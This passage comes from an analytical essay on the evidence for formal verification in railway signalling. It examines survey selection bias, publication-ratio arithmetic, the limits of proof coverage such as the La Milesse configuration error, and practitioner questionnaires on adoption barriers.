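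Better tools might still have gone unused without a customer who insisted on them. As long as engineers had to repeat all the usual tests, a proof tool was an extra expense unless it found mistakes early enough to avoid rework. Taylor and colleagues estimated that early deployments could save 5–10% of the cost of developing the data, but this was a forecast. SafeCap was first used commercially in response to the British requirement for automated checks, and Alstom's tool also followed Network Rail's demands. The timing suggests that railway failures did more than two decades of successful demonstrations to bring proof into use.

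SSI is therefore poor evidence that the railway industry had adopted formal verification by the 1990s, but much better evidence that proof can now work on ordinary main-line data from several suppliers, which neither SACEM nor Line 14 could show.

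## How projects became the published record

The early papers on SSI made formal verification look more common than it was. Surveys of industrial projects ought to be a better guide, because their authors contacted the people who did the work. The survey findings strongly favoured formal methods, but how far those findings apply to railways in general depends on how the authors found their cases and what kinds of project they would have missed.

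### How the surveys chose their cases

Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) examined twelve projects for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, which three American and Canadian government agencies supported. They sent questionnaires, read the literature, held interviews and asked participants to review drafts. They believed the cases were representative of industrial-grade projects. Craigen (1993) listed all twelve when announcing the report on a mailing list, and only one, the train protection system SACEM, came from a railway.

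The Praxis case illustrates how Craigen and colleagues chose projects to study. Praxis, a British software company, had carried out more than a dozen significant projects with formal methods in three years, and the researchers considered four of them real industrial applications. They wanted to study its work on London's air traffic control, but that project was only just finishing and Praxis had not yet analysed the results. They chose a software design toolset instead, partly because it was complete and had data. The choice was sensible, but a project that had failed halfway could not have met the same conditions.

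For SACEM, the interviewers spoke to four people from GEC Alsthom and one from RATP. Nobody from the two other suppliers or from SNCF, the other customer, attended. GEC Alsthom showed the interviewers how many hours its staff had spent on each task but asked them to keep the details confidential, so they published only totals and percentages.

Woodcock and colleagues cast a wider net in 2007 and 2008. They invited as many communities as they could reach and gathered data on 62 industrial projects that they knew had used formal techniques. Transport was the largest single field. For 56 of the projects, the answers came from people who had worked on them, and the other six entries came from the literature. Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the communities where they had the strongest contacts. They also expected people who saw no value in formal methods to be under-represented.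 Their results were as follows:

| Effect of formal methods on | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |

Respondents were most confident about quality, which is the hardest of the three to check. An engineer can compare a project's cost with its budget, but has to imagine the same software built another way to say that its quality improved. One respondent admitted that a judgement about maintenance costs rested on "hypothetically assumed fault rates" for conventional software.

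The survey also asked whether the use of formal methods had been successful. 95% agreed, 5% had mixed opinions and nobody disagreed. Three-quarters intended to use a similar method again, and the rest said they possibly would.

Other collections do not claim to cover failures. Hubert Garavel and Susanne Graf compiled a list of 30 success stories, one for each year from 1982 to 2011, many of them from railways. The list is useful for finding well-documented examples, but because it includes exactly one success a year, readers cannot tell from it whether the use of formal methods was growing or shrinking, or what share of attempts failed. In the abstract of *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek and colleagues likewise say that they present "successful applications".

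The collections also overlap, so a reader who goes through them all will meet the same few railway projects several times. According to the 2026 history by ter Beek and colleagues, an influential 1996 survey by Edmund Clarke, Jeannette Wing and others reused the railway example from Craigen and colleagues and added one on interlocking rules. The railway projects that Woodcock and colleagues chose to describe in detail were SACEM, Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle. Their figures for the last two came from B's inventor, Jean-Raymond Abrial.

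### Who wrote the project reports

Most of the people who described the showcase projects had worked on them or sold the tools. Matra's engineers wrote about Line 14, Siemens staff about its successors, and the SafeCap team about SafeCap. Insiders can report things that nobody else knows, and some have been frank about problems. But people in different roles notice different things. On Line 14, the supplier reported that nobody had found a bug after the proofs, while the customer's testers reported 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software.

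Both reports may well be accurate. The contrast between them is visible only because RATP had its own validation team and let its members publish. For the Roissy shuttle and the Canarsie line, the usual figures come from Siemens and Abrial, and there is no well-known count by the customer to compare them with.

Craigen and colleagues' account of SACEM is especially valuable because they were outsiders. But they got most of their information from participants, and they were also formal methods specialists.

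### What 328 papers contain

For *Formal Methods in Railways*, Ferrari and ter Beek (2021) searched four scientific databases for papers that combined a term such as "formal" or "theorem prov*" with one such as "railway", "interlocking" or "train control". The search returned 4,346 papers. They kept 724 after reading titles and abstracts, then read these in full and scored each on a ten-point quality checklist. The final set contained 328 papers from 1989 to 2020, including 36 found through the reference lists of the best papers. Neither researcher assessed papers he had co-written.

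They left out books, keynote talks, papers of four pages or fewer and anything without peer review. These rules exclude advertising, but also conference slides, magazine articles and company reports, which contain much of what outsiders know about SACEM, Line 14 and PERF.

Academics had written 68% of the papers without any co-author from industry. Another 24% had authors from both, and 8% had authors only from industry. Ferrari and ter Beek also sorted the papers by how close the work came to a working railway:

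| Closest contact with industry | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, only toy problems | 17 | 5% |
| An industrial problem treated in the laboratory | 222 | 68% |
| Results checked with railway experts | 51 | 16% |
| Development of a railway product | 18 | 5% |
| Between two of these categories | 20 | 6% |

Seventy-nine papers, or 24%, were classed as industrial. Most of those describe work that railway experts had looked at, which falls far short of use in passenger service.

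The evidence in the papers was also fairly weak. In 41% of them, the authors applied their method to an example problem to show how it works. Another 38% were experience reports, in which people describe, usually in retrospect, how they used a method on something real. A further 13% fell between the two. Only five papers were case studies in the strict sense, with research questions and systematic data collection from several sources. Ferrari and ter Beek found no controlled experiments.

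They want researchers to turn experience reports into case studies, and examples into laboratory experiments that compare tools or test how easily people learn them. This would help reduce selection bias, because someone considering an experience report already knows how the project ended and can quietly decide not to write it. Researchers who set their questions at the start have something to publish even if the project goes badly, and their partners will notice if they publish nothing.

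In an experiment, a lecturer could give two groups of students the same faulty interlocking data, have one group use a model checker and the other write tests, and count the errors each group found. This would separate the effect of the method from the effect of unusually good engineers, which no showcase project can do. But readers would learn little from it about how well the method works on a five-year project with changing requirements and hundreds of documents.

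Ferrari and ter Beek did not record whether each application succeeded, so their study cannot provide a success rate. They found that 44% of the papers appeared after 2015, but that the number of industrial papers began to fall after a peak in 2015 and 2016. They call this decline worrying and suggest that companies may have lost interest, or that academics may be working on techniques that are not ready for industry. A footnote offers a more positive explanation, that some methods have become established in industry. A company that has used a method for fifteen years has little reason to write another paper about it, so the number of papers could fall while use rises.

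Frequent publication also affects which subjects later authors choose. Ter Beek and colleagues, including Thierry Lecomte of CLEARSY, focused their history on the B method and on model checking of interlockings. They justified this focus partly by citing the mapping study, which had found both to be common. The focus is reasonable for a history of research, but it gives more attention to the methods that already have the most papers.

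### How far publication could distort the success rate

Suppose 100 railway projects try formal methods and half succeed. If companies publish accounts of 30% of the successes and 3% of the failures, the published record will contain 15 successes and, on average, 1.5 failures. Formal methods will then appear to succeed 91% of the time, almost twice the true rate of 50%, even if every published account is accurate.

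Let *s* be the true success rate and *k* the publication ratio, which is how many times likelier a success is to be published than a failure. Then:

published success rate = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

In the example, *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 30 ÷ 3 = 10, so the result is 5 ÷ 5.5, or 91%. The publication rates affect the result only through their ratio, so if companies published 60% of successes and 6% of failures, there would be twice as many papers but the result would still be 91%.

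The table below shows the effect of the ratio. The middle column starts from a true success rate of 50%. The last column works backwards from a published rate of 92%, the share of projects that reported better quality in the survey by Woodcock and colleagues.

| Publication ratio | Published success rate if half of projects succeed | True success rate if 92% of published projects succeed |
|---|---|---|
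| 1 | 50% | 92% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% |
| 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 30 | 97% | 28% |

A published success rate of 92% could therefore come from a method that nearly always works or from one that usually fails. The publication ratio of ten is only an illustration, so the closeness of 91% and 92% is not evidence that half of all projects failed. Nobody has measured the actual ratio for railway projects, because that would require counting unpublished failures.

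The two percentages also measure different things. Woodcock and colleagues asked about quality, and the remaining 8% of projects reported no effect or had no data, neither of which means the project failed. The researchers also found projects through invitations and personal contacts as well as publications, so the relevant ratio would have to account for who was invited and who replied.

The question about overall success is a better test of the model. With a true success rate of one half and a ratio of ten, about 9% of the visible projects should be failures, or five or six out of 62. If all 62 respondents answered, the probability of seeing none would be about 0.3%, so bias on that scale would not by itself explain why nobody disagreed. Perhaps more than half of projects succeed, or the bias is much stronger than ten to one. Reluctance to call their own work a failure probably also played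 some part, since nearly all respondents were describing projects they had worked on.

### Successes that companies keep to themselves

Supporters of formal methods can reply that the published record leaves out many successes too. Miller, writing from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, makes this case in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*. Unlike researchers, companies do not need to publicise their use of formal methods, and according to Miller, firms that develop safety-critical or security-critical systems routinely use their own formal tools and publish little about them. Other successes go unrecognised because people call them something else, such as "model-based development". One of Miller's examples is Prover Plug-In, a commercial model checker that engineers have used extensively to check railway signalling.

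Outside researchers have trouble getting material. A company is unlikely to release the specification of a product still in development, because a competitor might read it, and it gains little from helping with a study of a finished product. A well-known case study of train control on BART, the commuter railway of the San Francisco Bay Area, exists because Sandia National Laboratories happened to be evaluating safety criteria for the new control system. In *A Survey*, de Groot, Hooman and colleagues (2001) then used the case study to discuss several formal approaches that could help engineers develop such a system. All of those approaches were unfinished, so although the paper concerns a real railway, it does not show that the railway used formal methods.

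In the model, companies would publish 15 successes and 1.5 failures. If confidentiality rules then block four-fifths of each, 3 successes and 0.3 failures remain. The published success rate is still 91% (3 ÷ 3.3), but a reader now sees about three projects instead of about 16 and will probably conclude that railways hardly ever use formal methods.

Secrecy would change the published success rate only if it affected successes and failures differently. If it blocked publication of four-fifths of the successes and none of the failures, the published rate would fall to 3 ÷ 4.5, or 67%. To cancel out a publication ratio of ten, it would have to block nine-tenths of the successes and no failures. That is hard to believe, because a supplier has at least as much reason to hide a failed project as a successful one.

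Only 18 papers in three decades describe the development of a railway product, but confidentiality is therefore a good reason not to conclude that formal methods are rare. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss doubts about the success rate.

Ferrari and ter Beek name publication bias and confidentiality as threats to their own study. They argue that strong industry participation and conferences aimed at practitioners reduce the problem. These probably make more industrial work visible, but they would do little to reveal failures, because participating companies still decide which projects to present.

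### Projects that gave up

The main surveys describe almost no failed railway projects. The closest documented cases are one project whose team gave up part of its proof and another whose team might have given up altogether. Neither Woodcock and colleagues nor Ferrari and ter Beek set out to find abandoned projects, so a dedicated search, especially one that included company archives, might find more.

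GEC Alsthom cut short the proof of KVS, an SNCF speed control system, to meet its deadlines. The company otherwise gave Craigen and colleagues a good report, saying that it had found no major problems in the software and had made formal methods part of its strategy. Its engineers later claimed that the system was "fully" developed in B, and a reader who found only that claim would not know that part of the proof was missing.

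SACEM itself was a near miss. Craigen and colleagues thought the effort to connect the original proofs with the later B specification may have been a turning point. Without a workable compromise, they wrote, the engineers might have abandoned formal methods or continued with an unwieldy one. SACEM could then have become an expensive failure, little known outside Paris and absent from lists of success stories.

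Several early tools for checking SSI data also had no lasting result, but they were research prototypes that no railway had adopted, so counting them as abandoned projects would be wrong.

Events at Rockwell Collins show how a failure can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it. Woodcock and colleagues describe the company's unsuccessful attempt to specify a small real-time program, and they say their survey included every project they describe in detail. Yet no survey respondent disagreed that formal methods had succeeded, so the company's answers presumably concerned its later and better work on microprocessors. Miller had reported the failed attempt in 1998, but it is not among the seven experiments introduced in the later retrospective.

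Some projects succeed without leading to wider use of their methods. At a 1992 NASA workshop, David Hamilton of IBM spoke about Cleanroom, a method that combines mathematical checks of code with statistical testing. He called its demonstration projects, which highly skilled developers had carried out, success stories. Nobody had ever found an error during operational use of the showcase program, which converted badly structured code into a cleaner form, but Cleanroom was still not widely used. Ford Aerospace used formal methods on a secure network gateway because its contract required them, and Craigen and colleagues found that the methods did not spread to the rest of the company.

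The 1993 survey included both projects among its twelve cases, so it was not limited to methods that had caught on. But a success rate would count both as successes, and a railway deciding whether to invest in training and tools also needs to know how many companies used the method again.

A complete list of projects would be more informative than more success stories. If a railway recorded every contract on which a supplier proposed to use formal methods, and later added the outcome, it would know its own failure rate whether or not anyone wrote a paper. The SafeCap team's account of its 26 interlockings is fairly close to such a list, and RATP presumably has the records to compile one for PERF.

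## How much of the railway the proofs covered

The proofs for Line 14 covered far less than the whole control system. In 1999, Matra's engineers described four subsystems, only one of which contained safety-critical software. Even there, they allowed for some safety-critical features written without B. In its 2019 tutorial, RATP said that 100% of the vital software was built with B, which would rule out those features. Matra's account is more likely to be right, since its engineers had to make the two kinds of code work together.

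When proved code calls a conventional routine, the engineer writes an assumption into the model about what the routine may return, and the theorem prover takes it as given. Suppose a hand-written routine supplies the train's speed, and the model assumes that the result is never below the true speed. The prover can then show that the braking function is safe for every such result. If the routine returns 0 when a sensor fails, the assumption is false and the train may not brake. No proof obligation fails, because none concerns the code inside the routine. Someone has to find the mistake by reading or testing that code.

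The same thing happens wherever a proof depends on something outside it, such as the movement of real trains, the configuration data or the brakes.

### Correct software and real trains

In a CBTC system, the zone controller draws a protection envelope around each train, a stretch of track that other trains must keep out of. Alstom used B to prove that the zone controller of its Urbalis 400 product calculated envelopes as specified. Passengers depend on something else, which is that the real train is inside its envelope:

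train ⊆ envelope

The symbol ⊆ means that every position on the left is also on the right. The software cannot check this because it has only a slightly old report of the train's position.

Suppose a train moving at 20 metres per second reports that its front is at 1,000 metres, and the controller may use that report for up to two seconds. By then the front could be at 1,040 metres. If the specification adds a margin of 30 metres, the envelope ends at 1,030 and the first 10 metres of the train may stick out of it. The B proofs all still succeed, because the program adds the 30 metres specified.

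Alstom, CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf therefore built their separate model, which included the trains' real positions, in Event-B. In such a model, a train can move, a message can arrive and the controller can calculate a new envelope, in any order the assumptions allow. The engineers must prove that none of these events leaves part of a train outside its envelope. In the example, the proof would fail until someone raised the margin to 40 metres or shortened the time a report remains valid.

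The real controller had about 12,000 lines of executable code. Ter Beek and colleagues report that the properties were essential for tuning or extending the algorithms safely, for instance when an engineer wants to cut a margin so that trains can run closer together. They do not report that Alstom's original algorithm was dangerous, so the case shows only that the B proofs had left a question open.

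### Checking the data

The proof of a general program also relies on assumptions about the track it will control. Siemens had about 300 such assumptions for a metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, gives a simple example. One section of the line had 11 sets of points, numbered 0 to 10, and the proof assumed that a table gave each set exactly one valid default state, coded 0, 1 or 2. The table gave sets 3 and 7 state 1 and the rest state 0, so the assumption held. If the entry for set 7 had been missing, the proof would not have applied to that section.

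Siemens first tried to check the assumptions with Atelier B, the tool it used for proving software. Theorem provers are good at reasoning about symbols, but this one ran out of memory on tables with thousands of entries. It could not handle 80 of the assumptions, so people checked those by hand, sometimes with huge paper spreadsheets, which took about a person-month. ProB, a model checker from Düsseldorf, instead calculates whether each assumption is true for the actual values. It checked all 300 in a few minutes and found exactly the faults people had found.

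CLEARSY's *Data validation in the Railways* gives the earlier duration as about six months. That may be calendar time, but the person-month figure comes from the people who did the work, one of whom was at Siemens.

RATP's tool, OVADO, also checks data against rules written in the B language. RATP had built separate checking programs for SACEM and Line 14, but these became very hard to maintain, according to Bonvoisin. RATP therefore redesigned OVADO in 2009 to work on any line, and has used it on lines 1, 3, 5 and 9. The tool reads both the engineers' description of the line and the data embedded in the equipment, so it can check that the line data obeys the safety rules and that the supplier translated it correctly. In a first trial on data from line 13, it checked 400 definitions and 125 rules in five minutes, according to CLEARSY.

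OVADO has two independent components that must reach the same result, so an error in one is unlikely to hide a fault. On line 6, engineers also used it to generate data for the equipment. This removes a manual step but makes the tool more critical, because a tool that generates data can introduce errors as well as miss them.

In the best-known test of such tools, engineers at Siemens planted three errors in some data and gave it to ProB. It found all three and a fourth, which, according to ter Beek and colleagues, was a real defect that manual review had missed. They do not describe the defect, so readers cannot judge how dangerous it was.

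The test is good evidence that manual review misses mistakes, but weaker evidence that ProB finds them all. ProB should detect any violation of its rules, so its success depends on whether the rules cover the mistakes people make. If three of those mistakes were chosen at random, rules that covered only 70% of them overall would still catch all three about a third of the time.

ter Beek and colleagues call data validation with B standard practice in railway projects worldwide. They list systems in Mexico City, Toronto, São Paulo and Panama, among others, but do not give the share of projects that use it. CLEARSY, Lecomte's employer, makes several of the tools.

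### The wrong number at La Milesse

In December 2019, a high-speed train took points at La Milesse at 165 km/h instead of 100 because of an error in configuration data. *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse (72)* (2021), by France's land transport accident investigators, BEA-TT, explains how the error went undetected. Crossovers on French high-speed lines normally allow 170 km/h, but the designers of this line had chosen slower points in a few places because they expected freight trains, although nobody the investigators met could remember seeing one there.

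An employee of the supplier, Hitachi Rail STS, spent a month typing data from paper plans into a file and entered 170 for this crossover. Every later check missed it:

| Check | What it compared | Why the error survived |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in turn | The typed file with the paper plans | Both overlooked it |
| A contractor | The generated configuration with the typed file | Both contained 170 |
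| Automatic tests | The final code with the generated configuration | Both contained 170 |
| Laboratory tests | The message to the train with the stored value | The equipment correctly sent 170 |
| Test trains | Mainly how the parts of the system worked together | The programme did not cover this speed |

Only the first check used the original plans. One of its checkers told investigators that nobody thought about the points, because on high-speed lines they were all 170. He also expected later tests to catch anything the check missed. Another checker had found the same mistake at a twin crossover nearby, but the company had no procedure for passing such findings on.

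In the data for the radio centre that controlled this crossover, the first checker found 23 other errors and the second found 10. If the second checker was looking at what the first had left, and both caught the same proportion of errors, the first had missed 10 out of every 23. That implies about 41 errors at the start and eight after both checks. The estimate is rough, and probably too low if the remaining errors were the hardest to spot, but it suggests that a third checker would not have found them all.

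BEA-TT called for formal methods to validate such files, which is why ter Beek and colleagues cite its report. A formal tool would have caught the error only with the right rule. A rule that every crossover must have a permitted speed would have accepted 170. A better one would be:

speed(c) ≤ limit(type(c))

Here *c* is a crossover, and the speed limit depends on the shape of its points. The slow points diverge at 1 in 21 and allow 100 km/h, while the usual ones diverge at 1 in 46 and allow 170 km/h. The rule works only if the type and the speed come from separate sources, because an employee who assumes all the points are the usual kind could enter both wrongly.

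BEA-TT does not describe the signalling software as formally developed, so La Milesse does not show a proved program failing. However, a program with no errors would still have sent the same 170 to the train.

### Brakes, drivers and neighbouring equipment

Safe software and correct data still have to work with machinery and people. Suppose a signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching. The signal turns red, but the train may be too close to stop, so the interlocking must not release the points beyond the signal straight away. Interlockings usually handle this with an approach zone. The interlocking releases the points at once if the train is outside the zone, but otherwise keeps them locked for a fixed time, and for longer if the train passes the signal.

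The zone has to be at least as long as the train's stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, a driver who takes three seconds to react travels 60 metres before braking. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 200 metres, so a 260-metre zone is just long enough. On wet rails the deceleration might fall to 0.8, which would increase the stopping distance to 310 metres. A train 280 metres from the signal is outside the zone, so the interlocking meets its specification when it releases the points, but the train runs 30 metres past the signal towards them.

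A proof of the interlocking program would not reveal this problem, because the program does not include the driver, the brakes or wet rails. A proof of the whole arrangement cannot succeed until someone states how quickly the driver reacts and how well the train brakes. CLEARSY has built an Event-B model of this kind of route cancellation in about 80 lines, and Atelier B proved it almost automatically. It is harder to find the right assumptions and someone who can confirm them.

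CLEARSY found a subtler case in its early work on CBTC systems. A train's calculated braking distance could be wrong if the train first rolled backwards while its motors were still losing power. The real track's slopes were probably too gentle for this to happen, but nobody had checked. The team found the problem only during the formal proof, after it had already agreed a careful written argument with the designers.

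### Proofs of whole systems

New York City Transit commissioned the first of these system-level proofs for the Flushing line of the subway, where Thales was installing a CBTC system alongside an existing interlocking. CLEARSY put several person-years into the proof between November 2010 and December 2012. It set out to prove that trains could not collide, derail on unlocked points or exceed their speed limits.

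The team began by inventing scenarios that might cause a collision and asking the designers why these could not happen. It turned the answers into a written argument, then rewrote that argument in Event-B. According to CLEARSY, every argument changed during this last step, usually because an assumption that had seemed clear turned out to be vague. The result was a list of assumptions about each part of the system, each with an accident that could follow if it were false.

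The proof covered the trains, the zone controllers, the interlocking and the operating procedures. It was detailed enough to include how the on-board computer detects slipping wheels. It did not cover the program code, message formats or the track database, and it did not show that the trains would run well. Engineers still had to study how often components might fail.

A second project for New York reused the models and took less than half the effort. It covered CBTC systems from any supplier that followed the city's interface specification. CLEARSY could not examine designs that did not yet exist, so it had to assume that each supplier's equipment would function as required. Those assumptions became requirements for the suppliers.

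RATP had a similar problem with Octys, its own CBTC system, in which one supplier's equipment can replace another's. Suppliers keep their designs confidential, and Bonvoisin writes that this made it very difficult to guarantee a complete safety argument. Comptier, Deharbe and colleagues (2017) add in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* that RATP was installing Octys on top of existing interlockings. The interlockings therefore had to behave as the new equipment required.

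RATP launched the Octys proof in April 2016. According to ter Beek and colleagues, moving from informal to formal reasoning often exposed gaps or unstated assumptions in the safety arguments, which the engineers could then correct. The proofs also identified the smallest set of assumptions that each safety property needed, which is useful to a railway that has to recheck those assumptions whenever it changes the system. But ter Beek and colleagues don't list the gaps or say how many could have led to an accident.

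In 2016 Bonvoisin wrote that the system level was far from mastered, and described a "Grail" for RATP's engineers, which was one continuous proof in two parts. They would first use Event-B to work down from the possible accidents to requirements for each piece of software, the data and the operating rules. They would then use PERF to show that the finished code and data met those requirements.

ter Beek and colleagues published their history in July 2026, and the situation had improved by then. Engineers had completed system-level proofs for several CBTC designs, and data checking had spread well beyond Paris. Proof had also reached RATP's new relay-based interlockings, with work from 2024 to 2026, and SNCF's new computer-based ones, where it was still under way. Bonvoisin had expected the first full use on the relay-based interlockings by 2019, so that part probably took longer than planned.

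The proofs of whole systems do not extend to the code, and the proofs of code start from requirements that people have written. Both kinds of proof have covered more since 2016, but people still have to connect them, and the history does not mention any railway that has joined the two.

### A small proved core

Engineers keep the safety-critical part of a railway small on purpose. The emergency brake backs up the ordinary driving controls, so proving those controls as well would cost a great deal and prevent few accidents. By this argument, the absence of safety-critical software from three of Line 14's four subsystems is a sign of good design, and the share of the code that Matra proved is the wrong measure.

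The argument is strong if the core really does ensure safety. To do so, the core must receive correct information, and nothing outside it must be able to stop it from acting. At La Milesse the on-board equipment was ready to brake the train, but it had the wrong limit. Matra's decision that three subsystems could not endanger anyone was also a claim about the whole railway. The B proofs did not establish that claim, so it had to rest on the engineers' analysis of possible accidents.

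The service record partly supports this argument. Ter Beek and colleagues describe no case in which a line with formally developed software had an accident caused by something outside the proof. A metro collision would be hard to keep quiet, so the absence of one is meaningful. Smaller failures are easier to miss. The train at La Milesse arrived on time and undamaged, and its driver never felt in danger. The error came to light because a jolt had thrown the barman off balance and the driver mentioned the jolt to a manager the next day. Even then, inspectors first checked the wrong crossover.

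## What railway practitioners report

Accounts of individual projects cannot show what engineers elsewhere in the industry do. Two projects in Shift2Rail, a public-private European rail research programme, tried to find out through questionnaires on formal methods in the late 2010s. ASTRail ran one and X2Rail-2 ran two.

### Who answered

For ASTRail, Basile and colleagues asked people at RSSRail 2017, a conference for academics and practitioners interested in applying formal methods to railways, to fill in a five-minute questionnaire, and 44 did. *Adopting Formal Methods in an Industrial Setting*, by ter Beek and colleagues, describes the two X2Rail-2 questionnaires and combines their results with those from ASTRail.

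| | ASTRail | X2Rail-2, small survey | X2Rail-2, large survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 44 | 17 of 22 people invited | 86 of 500 people invited |
| Researchers or academics | 50% | One third | 5% |
| Industry | 48% from railway companies, 2% from aerospace and defence | One third from suppliers, one quarter from infrastructure managers | 38% from infrastructure managers, 28% from engineering firms, 16% from suppliers |
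| Experience in railways | 39% had more than 10 years | 10 years on average | 20 years on average |
| Experience of formal methods | 52% had more than 10 years | 9 years on average | More than half had used them, directly or indirectly |

The large X2Rail-2 survey came closest to representing the ordinary signalling industry, because few of its respondents worked in research and most had worked in the railway industry for decades. But its questions did not cover which tools people used, and the published figures on types of system and stages of development come from the other two surveys.

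### What they used formal methods for

Only 7% of the ASTRail respondents said that neither they nor their teams had used formal methods in an industrial railway project. Of the others, 61% had used them on interlockings and 41.5% on train protection or train control. Interlockings were also the most common application in the small X2Rail-2 survey, followed by on-board software.

Respondents used formal methods mostly in the early stages of development. In ASTRail, 74% had used them for specification and 74% for formal verification, but only 31% for generating code. In the small X2Rail-2 survey, 69% had used them for software requirements, 63% for design and 38% for coding. Line 14's engineers started with an abstract model and developed it into generated code, which cannot have been usual even among these enthusiasts.

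Only two people in the small X2Rail-2 group (13%) had used formal methods to configure a system. In the 2026 history, however, ter Beek and colleagues describe formal checking of configuration data as standard practice worldwide. The practice may have spread since the survey, or respondents may not have thought of data checking as "system configuration". Or a few specialist firms may do most of the checking, and a survey of 17 people could easily miss them.

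The B method and its relatives were the most popular tools in ASTRail by a wide margin. Respondents also named about 40 others, each used by only a few people. Academics and practitioners had just five answers in common:

- the B family;
- the Matlab tools, which include the simulation package Simulink;
- SCADE, a commercial tool for designing control software;
- Petri nets, a notation for systems in which several things happen at once;
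- Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs.

The other tools the academics named were mainly research tools, most often the model checkers NuSMV and SPIN. Basile and colleagues suggest that universities often supply the advanced verification in joint projects. If so, a company can take part in a successful project and still have no one who could repeat it.

### How far to trust the figures on use

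The ASTRail team treated the three people with no industrial experience as outliers and discarded their later answers about use. This hardly changed the results. Of the remaining 41 people, 25 (61%) had worked on interlockings, and those 25 would still be 57% of all 44. The reasoning is more troubling. A study of how widely an industry has taken up formal methods mainly needs to find out how many people have never used them, so it should not treat those people as outliers.

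Basile and colleagues give a margin of error of 10.5 percentage points at 85% confidence. At the more usual 95%, it would be about 14 points. Both figures are valid only if the 44 people were a random sample of an assumed 1,000 who apply formal methods in railways, but they had chosen to attend a conference on the subject. Even a perfect sample of those 1,000 would not represent railway engineers who do not apply formal methods.

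X2Rail-2's large survey drew on a broader group, but 414 of the 500 people invited did not answer. Suppose that 44 of the 86 respondents, just over half, had used formal methods. The share among everyone invited would then be 9% if none of the other 414 had used them, and 92% if all of them had. The true share is probably well inside that range, and probably below one half, because people with no experience of a subject are less likely to answer questions about it.

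Respondents could also report having "used" formal methods without applying them themselves. The large survey counted indirect use, which might include managing a contract on which somebody else did the proofs. ASTRail's respondents could answer for their teams, so three colleagues at the same conference could all report one project. Surveys of people therefore cannot show what share of signalling systems have been formally verified. If ten people work on one verified interlocking and one person works on each of ten unverified ones, half of the people will report using formal methods, but only one interlocking in eleven is verified.

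None of the questionnaires defined "formal". Some respondents listed Simulink and SCADE as tools for formal verification, and ter Beek and colleagues say they accepted a "rather liberal" idea of a formal tool. RATP used a narrower definition, and Bonvoisin counts SCADE among the semi-formal approaches that do not include proof. Simulating a Simulink model of a braking controller a hundred times may be useful, but it gives a very different kind of assurance from the proofs on Line 14.

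Nearly all of these problems inflate the figures, so the surveys probably overstate how much railways use formal methods. Confidentiality could have kept some users away from the conference, but there would have to be very many of them to offset the non-users who had no reason to go.

### What they wanted and what stood in the way

The questionnaires are more useful as evidence about barriers. In a two-hour brainstorming session, the ASTRail team listed sixteen qualities that a tool might have. Respondents could tick up to five that mattered most for use in the railway industry.

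| Quality of the tool | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity (stable and ready for industry) | 75% | 33 |
| Easy for a railway software developer to learn | 45.5% | 20 |
| Good documentation | 43.2% | 19 |
| Easy to fit into the process that the CENELEC standards require | 36.4% | 16 |
| Low cost | 13.6% | 6 |
| Flexible licences | 11.4% | 5 |
| Choice of computing platforms | 9.1% | 4 |

Respondents could tick at most five of the sixteen qualities, so on average a quality could be chosen by no more than 5/16 of them, or 31%. Maturity was far above that and ease of learning was also above it, but fit with the standards process was above it by only two or three people. The second, third and fourth qualities could easily have come in a different order with a different group of 44 respondents.

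Low cost scored well below the average. Basile and colleagues explain that railway products are so expensive to develop and certify that companies can tolerate the price of a tool that reduces those costs. This is plausible, but a licence is only a small part of the cost of adoption. A company also has to train people and change its process, and its first project may be late. Half of the respondents were academics, who do not usually bear these costs. Answers in the small X2Rail-2 survey also differed on the importance of cost, so this result is less certain than the demand for maturity.

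A wish for mature tools does not prove that existing tools are immature. Car buyers would rank good brakes highly even if every car on sale had them. "Mature" is also vague. As ter Beek and colleagues admit, it could mean that a tool has been around for years, looks polished or rarely crashes.

*Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021) disputes that the tools are the problem. It describes them as mature and reports that practitioners who assessed them found their usability acceptable, even though most aspects of it had looked poor in principle. It also questions whether formal methods are hard to learn, citing conflicting reports about tools that require advanced mathematics. But it concedes that using most tools effectively requires expertise in both formal methods and the particular tool. An engineer may find a tool usable and still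 not know which properties to prove with it.

The X2Rail-2 project asked the signalling industry about obstacles more directly and published the findings in deliverable D5.1. According to ter Beek and colleagues' summary in the 2026 history, the industry expected formal methods to make systems safer, improve requirements and lower costs. The main obstacle was the learning curve, and formal methods had a reputation for being too difficult for "ordinary engineers". Respondents thought more standardised interfaces between systems would help.

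According to a Shift2Rail funding call that Mazzanti quotes, the survey also found that the managers had the familiar doubts about cost and risk. Basile, ter Beek and colleagues (2020) add in *Designing a Demonstrator of Formal Methods for Railways Infrastructure Managers* that railways are notoriously more cautious about new technology than other transport sectors. Shift2Rail responded by paying for the demonstration project that produced the cost-benefit analysis of the handover protocol.

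The right remedy depends on whether formal methods are hard to learn or only thought to be. A convincing demonstration might be enough if engineers could learn the methods in a few months but believe they cannot. If the methods really take years to learn, a demonstration by experts will only confirm the engineers' fears.

Experts are fairly confident that formal methods are profitable, though not quickly. In a 2020 survey of 130 formal methods experts from academia and industry, cited in the 2026 history, 58.5% said that the methods are profitable in the medium and long term, 15% said immediately, and 12.3% said only in the long term. Just 2.3% saw no return. A manager who must deliver one signalling contract on time could believe these experts and still decide not to start using formal methods on that contract.

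People who like formal methods have little reason to exaggerate how hard the methods are to use, so their complaints are more credible than their figures on use. Many had also experienced the problems themselves. However, the surveys largely missed engineers who had considered the methods and decided they were not worthwhile. "Too hard to learn" is a rather comfortable explanation for people who promote a method, because it implies that more training would solve the problem. Engineers who had abandoned the method might have given reasons that its promoters would find less comfortable.

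### Other industries

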